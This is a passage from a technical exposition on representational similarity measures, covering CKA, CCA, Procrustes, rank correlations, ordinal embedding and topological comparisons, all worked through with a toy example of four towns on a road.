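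The matrix *XX*ᵀ then contains the inner product of every pair of inputs in the first network, and *YY*ᵀ does the same for the second. Multiplying the matching entries of the two tables and adding up the results measures their overlap. Kornblith and colleagues point out that this sum equals ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖²<sub>F</sub>, the sum of the squared entries of *Y*ᵀ*X*, which is often much quicker to compute. Dividing by the sizes of the two tables gives

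CKA = ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖²<sub>F</sub> / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖<sub>F</sub> × ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖<sub>F</sub>).

Without the division, doubling all the activations in one network would quadruple the score. With it, the score always lies between 0 and 1.

CKA is the cosine between two tables of centred inner products. Each table contains the same information as the corresponding distances, because the squared distance between two inputs is the sum of their inner products with themselves, minus twice their inner product with each other. CKA therefore equals 1 exactly when the two sets of Euclidean distances are proportional.

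In the example, the arithmetic is:

- Network 1: 3306.25 / (28.75 × 115) = 1
- Network 2: 120.31 / (28.75 × 4.37) = 0.96
- Network 3: 576 / (28.75 × 26) = 0.77

For Network 2, the numerator is 2.75² + 6.36² + 8.50². For Network 3, which has a single unit, the formula reduces to the squared correlation between the towns' positions in the network and on the road.

| Measure | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 |
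|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation of distances | 1 | 0.99 | 0.47 |
| Cosine of distances | 1 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | 1 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Linear CKA | 1 | 0.96 | 0.77 |

The "kernel" is the function that compares two inputs. Kornblith and colleagues also tried a Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖*x* − *y*‖² / 2σ²), in place of the inner product. The width σ controls how much small distances count relative to large ones. The two kernels gave similar results in most of their experiments, and "CKA" without further detail usually means the linear (inner-product) version.

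### Which linear maps to ignore

All the scores in the table stay the same under rotation and uniform scaling if the dissimilarity matrices contain Euclidean distances. Other measures stay the same under every invertible linear map, including a stretch along a single axis.

The argument for ignoring all invertible linear transformations is that the next layer can compensate for them. A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. If we multiply the activations by an invertible matrix *A* and the weights by *A*⁻¹, the two changes cancel and the output stays the same. Stretching the activations therefore seems to make no difference to how the network works.

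Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of units in each network such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible across inputs. It then finds further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations or their squares. Applying an invertible linear map to either network leaves the result unchanged, because new weights can undo the map. Linear regression predicts each unit in one network from a weighted sum of the units in the other. Its score, the share of variance explained, does not change under invertible linear maps of the predicting network but can change under those of the predicted one.

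Kornblith and colleagues prove that measures that ignore all invertible linear maps treat every full-rank representation as equivalent once a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs.

To prove this, suppose *X* and *Y* are two such representations with the same number of units. No input's pattern in either is a weighted sum of the others', so we can add rows to each until it is a square, invertible matrix. Multiplying the inverse of the enlarged *X* by the enlarged *Y* gives an invertible matrix *A* with *XA* = *Y*. An index that doesn't change under multiplication by an invertible matrix must therefore give *X* and *Y* the same score against any third representation.

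Network 2 is already in this position, because centring removes one dimension and so three units are enough for four towns. CCA and a regression that predicts the road from the network both give Network 2 a perfect 1. They would still do so if B and D swapped places, or if the towns were at any other four points that don't lie in one plane. Network 3 scores 0.77 on both.

The theorem alone is only a reason to use many more inputs than units, which researchers can often do. Kornblith and colleagues' other arguments apply to any number of inputs. They say that stretching affects training. In a linear network, gradient descent (the standard method of adjusting the weights in small steps) learns first along the directions in which the inputs vary most, so stretching the inputs changes what the network learns early on. Networks that start from different random weights also end up with similar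 directions of large variance, and so with similar distances between inputs. A measure that ignores stretching cannot distinguish a pair of networks that agree only in those directions from a pair that agree only in directions of tiny variance.

The same considerations favour ignoring rotations. The order of a layer's units is arbitrary, and reordering them is a rotation or reflection. If the initial weights come from a distribution with no preferred direction, as they commonly do, rotating the activations doesn't change the distribution of training trajectories. Ignoring uniform scaling is also harmless, but a measure that ignores both rotations and a separate rescaling of each unit must ignore every invertible linear map, since any such map can be built from rotations and rescalings.

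Kornblith and colleagues tested the measures on ten image classifiers with the same ten-layer architecture and different random starting weights. For each layer in one network, they checked whether the most similar layer in another was the one in the same position. Linear CKA picked the right layer 99.3% of the time, linear regression 45.4%, and the best version of CCA 15.1%. This is good evidence that CKA can match layers, if layers in the same position ought to be the most similar. But when they repeated the test on Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, all the measures did reasonably well, so the size of CKA's advantage depended on the kind of network.

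### Directions of high variance

A layer's activations usually vary much more in some directions than in others. Kornblith and colleagues rewrite CKA to show how much each direction counts. Let λ<sub>*i*</sub> be the variance of the first network along its *i*th principal direction, *u*<sub>*i*</sub> the list of the inputs' positions along that direction (scaled to length 1), and μ<sub>*j*</sub> and *v*<sub>*j*</sub> the same for the second network. Then

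CKA = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> Σ<sub>*j*</sub> λ<sub>*i*</sub> μ<sub>*j*</sub> (*u*<sub>*i*</sub>·*v*<sub>*j*</sub>)² / (√Σλ<sub>*i*</sub>² × √Σμ<sub>*j*</sub>²).

CKA weights the agreement between two directions in proportion to the product of their variances. Mean squared CCA is the same double sum without these weights, divided by the number of directions in the smaller network.

This weighting explains the odd ranking in the table. Network 2's three principal directions contain 73%, 20% and 7% of its variance. Positions along the largest one match positions on the road almost perfectly, with a squared correlation of 0.997. The bends in the road are in the other two directions, which barely affect CKA because the largest direction accounts for 92% of the sum of *squared* variances in its denominator. Procrustes adds up the singular values instead of their squares (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026, *Contravariance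 Theory*), so the smaller directions count for more. Network 2 is well aligned with the road but has the wrong shape, and *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) explains that differences of shape lower the Procrustes score, while differences of alignment lower CKA.

CKA can also be read as a measure of how closely linear decoders on the two networks agree. Suppose every input has a random number, and a linear decoder on each network is trained to predict these numbers. After one small step of gradient descent from zero weights, the first network's predictions are proportional to *XX*ᵀ*z*, where *z* is the list of random numbers, and the second's are proportional to *YY*ᵀ*z*. The dot product of the two sets of predictions, averaged over many random lists, is proportional to ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖²<sub>F</sub>, the numerator of CKA, and normalising it in the same way gives CKA itself. If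 the decoders train to completion instead, the same average gives mean squared CCA, up to a factor that depends on the widths of the two networks.

CKA is the average agreement between barely trained decoders over all possible tasks, and CCA is roughly the same average for fully trained decoders. An average over random tasks is a poor guide to agreement on any particular task. If a network needs to detect something that moves its activations only slightly, it can have a high CKA with another network that lacks that information altogether.

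Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *On the Inadequacy of CKA as a Measure of Similarity*, found that one can sometimes change CKA heavily without substantially changing what the network does. As a toy example, suppose a single unit has activations 0, 1, 3 and 7 for the four towns, and the next layer checks only whether the activation is above 2. Moving A's activation from 0 to −70 changes none of the answers, but lowers CKA with the road from 1 to 0.42.

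CKA can also be high when the next layer gives wrong answers. If a second network also has A at −70 but swaps B and D, putting them at 7 and 1, the next layer gets both towns wrong. CKA between the two networks is still 0.98, because the distances to A are much larger than the others.

Brain data show a milder version of the same effect. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) compared brain areas during scene perception using both CKA and RSA with a Pearson comparator. The two sets of results correlated at 0.91 across areas, and both revealed the same two processing streams. But CKA gave relatively higher scores to a region of the higher visual cortex than to early visual areas. The study attributes this to CKA's sensitivity to a few dominant components, which are often stronger in higher areas, while early visual areas spread their information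 over many finer ones. Unlike a Pearson comparator, CKA cannot be negative, so it cannot reveal that two areas have opposite geometries, where pairs that are close in one area are far apart in the other.

### What a high score implies

CKA, Procrustes and regression can disagree widely, but Yamins and Nayebi prove that a high linear CKA guarantees a close fit by the other two. If linear CKA between two layers is close enough to 1, some combination of shift, rotation and uniform scaling takes the activations of the narrower layer close to those of the wider one. Regression can use any linear map and a shift, including this combination, so it must fit at least as well.

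Their bound also shows how close is close enough. Let *r* be the rank of the difference between the two tables of centred inner products, after rescaling one of them to the size of the other. The share of the wider layer's variance that the map leaves unexplained is at most

√(2*r*(1 − CKA)) × ‖*YY*ᵀ‖<sub>F</sub> / ‖*Y*‖²<sub>F</sub>.

For the road and Network 2, *r* is 3, so the bound is √(6 × 0.0415) × 4.37 / 5.75 = 0.38. The road must therefore account for at least 62% of the variance in Network 2, and it accounts for 73%. Both figures are well below the CKA of 0.96. The bound gets weaker as *r* grows, and in layers with hundreds of directions, a few of them dominant, it may guarantee nothing unless CKA is extremely close to 1. It also depends on the linear kernel, because with other kernels a CKA of 1 doesn't imply that a linear map connects the two layers.

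Conversely, Yamins and Nayebi construct pairs of layers that compute the same function, and that regression can map onto each other perfectly, but whose CKA is arbitrarily close to zero. Consider a layer with one unit for how far east a town is and another for how far north, where the two coordinates are uncorrelated and vary equally. Network E has *M* copies of the eastward unit and one northward unit, while network N has one eastward unit and *M* copies of the northward unit. The next layer can divide its weights among the copies, so both networks can produce the same output. However, the copies stretch east-west distances in network E and north-south distances in network N. The CKA between them is 2*M* / (*M*² + 1), which is 0.20 for ten copies and 0.02 for a hundred.

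CKA is arguably right here, because the two networks have different distances and so don't match at the metric grade. Yamins and Nayebi consider such differences irrelevant to the task and propose removing them by giving each distinct unit equal weight, regardless of its scale or number of copies. Under further assumptions, including that neither network has redundant units after this reweighting, a good regression fit does imply a high CKA. Whether to reweight depends on whether one wants the comparison to reflect the number of copies.

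Neuroscientists face the same issue because they record only some of the neurons. Yamins and Nayebi imagine a brain area with *K* patches that have unrelated geometries of equal size. If an electrode array covers only one patch, the cosine between that patch's table of similarities and the whole area's is 1/√*K*. With sixteen patches the cosine is 0.25, so the recording would be a poor metric match for the area it came from, and recording more neurons from the same patch wouldn't help.

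In practice the measures agree better than these constructions suggest. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image classifiers. For each pair, they measured how well a rotation, a rotation with uniform scaling, or any linear map with a shift could reconstruct each layer from the other. Among fully connected networks, the reconstruction score for rotations with scaling predicted CKA well (*R*² = 0.94) and RSA nearly as well (0.91). CKA therefore seems usually to track how well a scaled rotation fits, at least for networks like these. The study didn't include Transformers or compare fully connected networks with convolutional ones.

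Almudévar and Ortega also tested whether similar layers are interchangeable. They trained a linear connection from one network's early layers to another's later layers and measured how much accuracy the combined network kept. As the reconstruction score approached 1, the probability of keeping at least 95% of the accuracy also approached 1, so high metric similarity is good evidence that two layers can support the same behaviour. But the combined network often kept its accuracy when the score was low, as it would for Networks E and N, so low metric similarity is poor evidence that two layers can't support the same behaviour.

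### Distance along a curve

All these measures use the straight-line distance between two points in activation space. If the activations for a continuous range of inputs form a curve or a curved surface, one could instead use the length of the shortest path that stays on it.

Suppose a fourth network folds the road into a hairpin. The towns A, B and C are at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (3, 0). After C, the road goes up to (3, 1) and then back to D at (0, 1). Every distance along the fold is the same as on the road, but in a straight line D is as close to A as B is. CKA with the road is 0.11, and the Pearson correlation between the distances is −0.20.

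Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Similarity Metrics for Neural Representations on Riemannian and Statistical Manifolds*, make the same point with a flat sheet and a rolled-up one. Distances and angles measured along the sheet are the same in both, but CKA and Procrustes give a large difference between the two. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino argue that geometry along the surface reveals more about a network's computations, and propose a measure of it called metric similarity analysis (MSA).

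MSA starts from the Jacobian *J*, a table of how fast each unit's activation changes as the input moves in each direction along the surface of possible inputs. The matrix *G* = *J*ᵀ*J* gives the lengths and angles of small input steps as they appear in the network's activation space. To compare two networks at an input, MSA uses their *G* matrices to find the directions in which the first network stretches small steps most and least relative to the second. If λ<sub>max</sub> and λ<sub>min</sub> are the squares of these two relative stretches, the difference between the networks at that input is 1 − √(λ<sub>min</sub>/λ<sub>max</sub>). MSA averages this difference over all inputs.

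In the experiments, MSA distinguished networks trained in the "rich" regime, in which the hidden layers learn new features, from networks trained in the "lazy" regime, in which the hidden layers barely change. The usual measures gave high similarity scores between the two.

However, MSA isn't quite a test of metric match along the surface, because its formula gives zero whenever one network stretches all directions equally at each input relative to the other, even if the amount differs from place to place. A road has only one direction, so the difference is always zero and Network 3 would count as a perfect match despite its wrong spacing. On a sphere, MSA would find no difference between the globe and a Mercator map, which preserves angles but makes Greenland look about as big as Africa. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino also consider a version that compares the two matrices with another formula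 and detects such differences. But that version is also sensitive to uniform scaling, so it would treat Network 1 as different from the road merely because it is larger.

The appropriate distance depends partly on how the rest of the network uses the activations. A linear readout that adds the hairpin's first coordinate to seven times its second gives the correct position for all four towns, but it places the point 50 kilometres along the road, which is at (2, 1) on the hairpin, at kilometre 90. A later layer that only takes weighted sums cannot use distances along the fold, whereas a layer that can compute nonlinear functions might recover them. The four towns alone don't reveal the fold, since the same four points could lie on a road that takes another route between them. To measure distance along a curve, a researcher needs many inputs from between the towns, or direct access to the function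 the network computes.

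## Matching rank order: the ordinal grade

The ordinal grade depends only on the order of the distances, not their sizes. Network 2, the road with right-angled bends, matches perfectly by this standard, but Network 3, the straight road with the wrong spacing, does not.

### Why researchers compare ranks

Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, Marieke Mur and Peter Bandettini compared dissimilarity matrices by rank when they introduced RSA in *Representational similarity analysis*. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, which Kriegeskorte co-wrote, explains why. A model of a brain region predicts distances between patterns of neural activity, but functional imaging records blood oxygen in small cubes of tissue that each contain many neurons. If one pair of neural patterns is twice as far apart as another, the recorded patterns may not be. Researchers rarely know exactly how the neural and recorded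 distances are related, so it is safer to assume only that a model predicts the order of the recorded distances.

Noise is another reason to compare rank order. Kriegeskorte (2015), in *Advanced topics talk*, says that rank correlation can be useful when measurement errors might distort a simple linear relationship. For example, noise that adds the same amount to every squared distance lengthens short distances more than long ones. This makes the relationship between measured and true distances curved but keeps their order the same.

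Similar reasoning applies when the two matrices come from different sources. *Computational neural dynamics of goal-directed visual attention in macaques* compared correlation distances between neural patterns with distances between locations on a screen, and used ranks to avoid assuming a linear relationship. That seems sensible, because a correlation distance can never exceed 2, while distances on a screen have no such limit. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* used ranks to compare neural networks with human similarity judgments, on the grounds that rank correlation ignores scale. Pearson correlation ignores scale too, but rank correlation also ignores uneven stretching that preserves the order.

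Ranking the distances discards their sizes. In simulations where the correct model was known, *Representational models* found that rank correlation picked it substantially less often than Pearson correlation did. The difference was probably larger than usual because the two candidate models gave similar rank orders, but the paper predicts that rank correlation will do worse in general.

### Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau

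Spearman's rho replaces each distance with its rank in its own matrix and then calculates the Pearson correlation between the two lists of ranks.

| Pair of towns | Rank on the road | Rank in Network 2 | Rank in Network 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| B–C | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| A–C | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| C–D | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| B–D | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| A–D | 6 | 6 | 6 |

If there are no ties, this simplifies to

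ρ = 1 − 6Σδ² / (*m*(*m*² − 1)),

where *m* is the number of pairs of items and δ is the difference between the two ranks of a pair. Network 2 scores 1. For Network 3, the squared differences are 9, 1, 4, 4, 4 and 0, which add up to 22, so ρ = 1 − 132/210 = 0.37.

Kendall's tau-a instead takes two entries at a time and checks whether both matrices put them in the same order. Six entries give fifteen such comparisons. The score is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of comparisons. The matrices for Network 3 and the road agree on ten comparisons and disagree on five, so τ<sub>a</sub> = 5/15 = 0.33.

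The choice of comparator matters most when a model predicts ties, as models that only sort items into categories do. Suppose that A, B and C are in one county and D is in another. A county model predicts the same short distance for A–B, B–C and A–C, and the same long distance for the three pairs that include D. Suppose also that a network represents positions along the road, but noise scrambles the three longest distances, so that the recorded order, from shortest to longest, is A–B, B–C, A–C, B–D, A–D, C–D. The road model is correct, but two of the three comparators below score the county model higher.

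| Comparator | Road model | County model |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman's rho | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Kendall's tau-b | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Kendall's tau-a | 0.73 | 0.60 |

Spearman's rho gives tied entries the average of the ranks they would otherwise occupy, here 2 and 5. These middle ranks are never far wrong, but the road model's specific predictions sometimes are. Tau-b has the same numerator as tau-a but a smaller denominator when there are ties, so predicting ties lowers a model's score less than it does under tau-a.

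Tau-a always divides by all fifteen comparisons. The county model gets nine right and ties the other six, which add nothing to its score. The road model gets the same nine right, plus four of the other six, and gets two wrong. Tau-a therefore scores a detailed model higher than a simplified one whenever the detail is right more often than wrong. The toolbox paper therefore recommends tau-a if any of the models predicts ties, and warns that Matlab's built-in function calculates tau-b. Kriegeskorte reports that even Pearson correlation can rank a model that predicts ties for difficult comparisons above the true model.

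Tau-a is slow to calculate for large matrices, so Schütt and colleagues proposed a faster alternative called rho-a. Tau-a also cannot reach 1 when the model predicts ties and the data have none. The county model could not score more than 0.60 here even if the network represented only counties, so a modest tau-a is not in itself evidence against a categorical model.

### One ranking or many

Both correlations put all pairs of items into a single ranking. One can instead rank each item's neighbours separately, using only comparisons that share an item, such as whether A is closer to B than to C. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (Soares, Gawade and colleagues, 2026) defines a score for each kind of comparison. The Triplet Similarity Index (TSI) is the share of comparisons with a common item that have the same result in both spaces. The Quadruplet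 Similarity Index (QSI) is that share for comparisons between pairs with no item in common, such as whether A is closer to B than C is to D.

With four towns, twelve of the fifteen comparisons share a town. Network 3 gets nine of those twelve right, for a TSI of 0.75, and one of the other three, for a QSI of 0.33. These add up to the ten agreements in its tau-a.

The two scores can differ much more than this. In an example by Soares and colleagues, four points lie on a line at 0, 1, *D* and *D* + 2, where *D* is large, and the last point then moves to *D* + 1. Each point's distances to the other three keep the same order, so TSI is 1. But the last two points used to be twice as far apart as the first two, and now both pairs are equally close, and QSI falls to 1/3. TSI can therefore be perfect even when the relative scale of separate clusters has changed, so claiming a match in the order of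 *all* distances requires comparing all of them.

Soares and colleagues prove that, without ties, TSI is 1 if and only if every item has the same set of k nearest neighbours in both spaces, for every k.

All these rank-based scores are robust to a few extreme points, because each point affects only the comparisons that involve it. In one test, Soares and colleagues took 1,000 random points and moved 2% of them further and further away. CKA eventually fell almost to zero, while TSI stayed around 0.94, roughly the share of comparisons that involve none of the moved points.

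### How much the order determines

Psychologists discovered in the 1960s that ranks often contain nearly as much information as distances. They had tables of similarity judgments and wanted to draw maps that placed similar items close together, but treating the judgments as distances would have assumed too much about them. Shepard, who later ran the experiment on the shapes of states, showed in 1962 that a computer could draw such maps from the order of the similarities alone. Joseph Kruskal gave the method its standard form in 1964.

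The method is called nonmetric multidimensional scaling. A researcher chooses a number of dimensions, and the program places the items as points in that space, often at random. It then finds the set of numbers that is closest to the current distances and has the required order, moves the points to reduce the gap between these numbers and the distances, and repeats. Kruskal called the remaining gap, relative to the size of the distances, the "stress". A stress of zero means the distances have exactly the required order.

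The order can determine a map because it imposes many constraints. Fifteen US states form 105 pairs, and a complete ranking of those pairs fixes the result of 5,460 comparisons between them. A flat map of fifteen points has only 30 coordinates, or 26 if we ignore its position, orientation and size.

With few items, matching the rank order still lets the distances vary a lot. Four towns on a line have the same order of distances as A, B, C and D if B–C is longer than A–B, and C–D is longer than both together. Town D could be 70 or 70,000 kilometres from A.

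Adding towns removes this freedom. Suppose towns E and F lie just on either side of the road's halfway point, so E is closer to the start and F is closer to the end. Any arrangement of the towns on a line that keeps the same order of distances must also have its halfway point between E and F. The same argument applies to each half of the road, then to each quarter, and so on until the towns run out.

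*Convergence rates for ordinal embedding* (2019) turns an argument of this kind into a bound. Let the road have length 1 with a town at each end, and let α be half the widest gap between neighbouring towns. If a second arrangement on a line has the same order of distances, some combination of shift, reflection and scaling brings every town to within

2α(log₂(1/α) + 3/2)

of its true position. For 101 evenly spaced towns, this is 9% of the road's length, and for 1,001 towns it is 1.2%. For the original four it is more than the whole length of the road, so the bound tells us nothing.

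Similar results hold in more dimensions. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Ordinal Multidimensional Scaling, Including Internal and External Unfolding* (2023), Shepard made the first real progress on the general question in a 1966 publication, by considering a continuum of items instead of a finite set. Matthäus Kleindessner and Ulrike von Luxburg proved the result for growing samples in 2014, and *Some theory for ordinal embedding* (2015) restates and extends their theorem.

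The theorem concerns a map that gives each item in a suitable region of *d*-dimensional Euclidean space, such as a finite union of balls, a new position in *d*-dimensional space. If the items fill the region and the map preserves the order of all distances, the map is a combination of shift, rotation, reflection and uniform scaling. If the items are a finite sample, the map approaches such a combination as the sample fills the region. *Some theory for ordinal embedding* shows that, for suitable regions, preserving the order of each item's neighbours by distance is enough.

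These are exactly the transformations that define the metric grade. So if the sample is dense enough and both arrangements have the same number of dimensions, an ordinal match is very nearly a metric match.

### What spare dimensions allow

The result fails without the proviso about dimensions. *Recovering metric from full ordinal information* (2015) makes the proviso explicit by considering maps from part of a *k*-dimensional space into that same space. A network usually has many more dimensions than the target it is compared with.

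The construction behind Network 2 works for any number of towns on a line. Each stretch of road between neighbouring towns becomes a step along its own axis, at right angles to all the others, and the length of the step is the square root of the length of the stretch. The distance between any two towns in the network is then the square root of the road distance between them, so the rank order matches perfectly and rho, tau-a, TSI and QSI are all 1.

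However many towns there are, any three form a right-angled triangle in the network's representation. Adding towns therefore doesn't make the represented road any straighter or bring it closer to a metric match. If the towns are evenly spaced, linear CKA with the actual road settles at about 0.95 and the Procrustes score at about 0.77 as more are added.

This construction needs one dimension fewer than there are towns, so a layer with 4,096 units could contain it for up to 4,097 towns, which is more items than many studies use. A different arrangement needs only one spare dimension, even for infinitely many towns. If we bend a straight road into a semicircle, the straight-line distance between two towns still increases with their distance along the road. Bending therefore preserves the entire order, although the two ends of the road are now much closer together than they were.

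With few items and many dimensions, an ordinal match can be even less informative. Suppose a network represents the four towns as the corners of a nearly regular tetrahedron, with distances of 1.01 for A–B, 1.02 for B–C and so on up to 1.06 for A–D, in the same order as on the road. Spearman's rho is 1, and even the Pearson correlation is 0.99. But the four towns are almost equally far apart in the network's activation space, and its CKA with the road is 0.62. Any other order of the distances could be produced in the same way, because the edges of a regular tetrahedron can always be changed slightly and independently. The same is true of more items in more dimensions.

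Soares and colleagues appeal to the uniqueness theorem to justify ordinal scores as measures of geometric alignment, and add that the number of constraints grows at least with the cube of the number of items. Both points are correct if the dimensions are fixed and equal. But if the number of dimensions can grow with the number of items, so can the number of coordinates that the constraints must determine. They say that the theorem holds only "under suitable conditions", but comparisons with a wide layer will usually violate the condition of equal dimensions.

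A perfect rank score in a wide activation space therefore does not imply a metric match. A researcher could check whether the activations use extra dimensions by measuring how much they vary outside the best-fitting space with the target's number of dimensions. In Network 2, 27% of the variance lies outside the best-fitting line, which indicates that the towns are not on a line.

### What order alone can rule out

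Rank order is better for ruling out a geometry than for establishing one. In *Ordinal Characterization of Similarity Judgments*, Victor, Aguilar and Waraich (2023) ask which kinds of geometry a set of rankings rules out. Their data are choices about which of two items is more like a third. They assume only that people choose the closer item more often, and they let the relationship between the difference in distance and the probability of choosing it vary from one comparison to the next.

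The simplest property tested is symmetry, meaning that the distance from *x* to *y* equals the distance from *y* to *x*. Suppose people judge *x* to be closer to *y* than to *z*, *z* to be closer to *x* than to *y*, and *y* to be closer to *z* than to *x*. If distances were symmetric, *x*–*y* would be shorter than *x*–*z*, which would be shorter than *y*–*z*, which would be shorter than *x*–*y*. This is impossible, so no map with symmetric distances can match these judgments.

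Another test concerns trees, in which the distance between two items is the length of the path between them along the branches. A straight line is a tree without side branches, so a ranking that no tree can produce also rules out a one-dimensional arrangement. Any four items can be divided into two pairs in three ways. If we add the two within-pair distances for each division, the two largest of the three sums are always equal on a tree.

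Four towns at the corners of a square break this rule, because the sum of the diagonals is larger than either sum of opposite sides. They would still break it if we replaced every distance *d* with any increasing function of *d*, because each diagonal would still be longer than each side. No line or tree can therefore have the same order of distances as a square. If the target is a line and a network's distances are ordered like a square's, switching to a dissimilarity measure that only applies an increasing function to those distances cannot produce an ordinal match.

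Victor and colleagues tried the test on simulated judgments. It readily excluded trees when the items lay on a circle. They also placed 13 points along a line with a bend in the middle. When the two arms met at 150 degrees, the bend reversed none of the rankings, and the test could not distinguish the bent line from a straight one. At 90 degrees some rankings changed, but not enough for the test to exclude a tree. At 30 degrees it excluded a tree, given enough reliable judgments.

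Victor and colleagues then asked whether perceived brightness has a single dimension. Three people viewed grey disks three at a time, each disk on a black or white surround, and picked the one whose brightness differed most from the others. When the analysis included only disks with the same surround, the judgments fitted a tree well, as they should if brightness is one-dimensional. When it mixed the surrounds, the fit was worse, by an amount that varied between people. On an index where 0 means full compatibility with a tree and −0.41 is the value without any data, one person scored between −0.26 and −0.17, and another between −0.08 and −0.03. A single dimension therefore describes some people's judgments less well than others', but the rankings do not rule it out for any of the three.

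## Matching neighbourhoods and connections: the topological grade

Network 3 fails at the ordinal grade, but it still matches the road at the topological grade because it keeps the towns in the right sequence.

Mathematicians define a topology on a set by specifying which of its subsets are open. In a space with distances, a subset is open if every point in it has some region around it, however small, that lies wholly inside the subset. Two spaces have the same topology if a homeomorphism (a continuous map with a continuous inverse) takes one onto the other. A topology does not require distances, and *Mathematical Aspects of Similarity and Quasianalysis* includes topologies built only from a list of which items are similar to which.

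The easiest way to tell two topologies apart is to count pieces and holes. An unbroken road is one piece with no holes. A ring road is one piece with a loop, which cannot shrink to a point without leaving the road. The surface of a football has no such loop, but it encloses a cavity. A torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, encloses a cavity and has two independent loops, one around the ring and one around the tube. Homeomorphisms never change these counts, so spaces with different counts have different topologies.

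### Why topological matches are cheap

Researchers can record only finitely many activation patterns, and a finite set of points has no informative topology. Each point has a ball around it small enough to contain no other point, so every subset is open. Any two finite sets with the same number of points therefore have the same topology.

To get an informative test, a researcher has to choose how close two items must be to count as connected. The result can depend on that scale and on how many items she has. In the hairpin network, for example, D is as close to A as B is, so with only the four towns, any scale that connects A to B also connects A to D. If there were a town every kilometre, each would be 0.1 units from the next and the two arms would still be 1 unit apart, so any scale between 0.1 and 1 would link only towns that are close along the road.

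Even with unlimited data, a topological match would often be easy to get. Suppose a layer is continuous and one-to-one, meaning it never gives two different inputs the same activations. If the set of inputs is bounded and closed (it includes its own boundary), the activations must have the same topology as the inputs.

To prove this, we show that inputs with nearly the same activations are close together. Suppose instead that a sequence of inputs stayed away from some input *x* while their activations approached those of *x*. Because the set is closed and bounded, some of these inputs would approach another input in the set, *y*. The layer is continuous, so their activations would approach those of *y*. But then *x* and *y* would have the same activations, and the layer would not be one-to-one.

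The set of inputs has to be closed. A road without its last point, for example, could bend into a circle so that its open end meets its starting point. That map is continuous and one-to-one, but it creates a loop.

The proof does not require training. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by random weights and then applies a strictly increasing function, such as the sigmoid, to each unit. If it has at least as many units as the input has dimensions, it is one-to-one with probability 1. Other layers can give different inputs the same activations. The ReLU function turns all negative values into zero, and a layer with too few units cannot keep all possible inputs apart. Even these layers may keep all the points of a single curve apart.

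Suppose a network receives photographs taken along a road. If the pixels change smoothly with the camera's position and no two photographs are identical, the photographs already form a curve in pixel space with the same topology as the road. An untrained one-to-one layer preserves that topology. The match between its activations and the road shows only that some continuous function could recover the camera's position from the activations. Second-order resemblance was supposed to add something to this claim about the information the activations carry.

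A topological match is more informative when the inputs don't already have the target's topology. *Evaluating State Space Discovery by Persistent Cohomology in the Spatial Representation System* distinguishes structure that comes from periodic inputs, such as the orientation of a visual stimulus, from structure that a network generates internally. Language models could have the second kind, because the words "December" and "January" are no closer as inputs than any other two words. If a model's activations for the twelve months formed a ring in calendar order, the model would have had to learn that arrangement.

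If a closed and bounded set of inputs has a loop that a continuous layer's activations lack, the layer must give the same activations to at least two different inputs in that set.

### A loop at every scale

Persistent homology examines every scale instead of choosing one. *Symmetric Divergence and Normalized Similarity* (Wang and Hu, 2026) describes the usual procedure. The researcher starts with unconnected items and gradually raises a distance threshold, linking any two items whose distance is at or below it. When three items are all linked to each other, she fills in the triangle between them, and she does the same for larger groups. She records the thresholds at which each piece, loop or cavity appears and disappears. The interval between those two thresholds is called a bar, and all the bars together form a barcode.

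Suppose six towns are evenly spaced on a ring road with a radius of 10 kilometres. In a straight line, neighbouring towns are 10 kilometres apart, towns two places apart are 17.3 kilometres apart, and opposite towns are 20 kilometres apart.

- Below 10 kilometres there are six separate pieces.
- At 10 kilometres every town links to its neighbours, so the six pieces become one and a loop appears.
- At 17.3 kilometres towns two places apart link up, and the resulting triangles fill the loop.
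- At 20 kilometres opposite towns link up, and no holes remain.

The loop has a bar from 10 to 17.3 kilometres. Between 17.3 and 20 kilometres, each town is linked to every town except the opposite one, and the filled triangles form a hollow octahedron. The barcode therefore also has a short bar for a cavity, although a ring road has no cavity.

With twelve towns instead of six, the loop would appear at 5.2 kilometres and still last until 17.3. Twelve random points in a wide layer would be almost equally far apart, so they would all link up at nearly the same threshold and any loop would fill in almost immediately. Long bars are therefore better evidence of a real hole than short ones, and researchers often decide how long a bar must be by comparing it with bars from shuffled data.

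Replacing every distance *d* with *g*(*d*), where *g* is an increasing function, doesn't change the order in which links form. Which holes appear, and in what order, therefore depends only on the rank order of the distances. The values at which bars begin and end do change, so the lengths of the bars depend on the sizes of the distances.

A barcode also doesn't show which item is where. A network that arranged the months in a ring alphabetically could have the same barcode as one that arranged them in calendar order. To find out whether a network represents the calendar, a researcher needs a measure that keeps track of which month is where.

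### Neighbours and spanning trees

Mutual *k*-nearest-neighbour overlap is one such measure. It is the fraction of an item's *k* nearest neighbours in one space that are also among its *k* nearest neighbours in the other, averaged over all items.

With *k* = 1, Network 3 scores 0.75. On the road, A's nearest neighbour is B, B's is A, C's is B and D's is C. Network 3 preserves the nearest neighbours of A, C and D, but B's nearest neighbour is C instead of A. With *k* = 3, every network scores 1, because each town's three nearest neighbours are always the other three towns.

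Another approach compares minimum spanning trees, which connect all the items with the smallest total length of links. Kruskal's algorithm finds such a tree by going through the pairs from closest to furthest and keeping each link that joins two groups of items not yet connected. On the road it keeps A–B, B–C and C–D. In Network 3 it finds the links in a different order (B–C, C–D, A–B) but keeps the same three.

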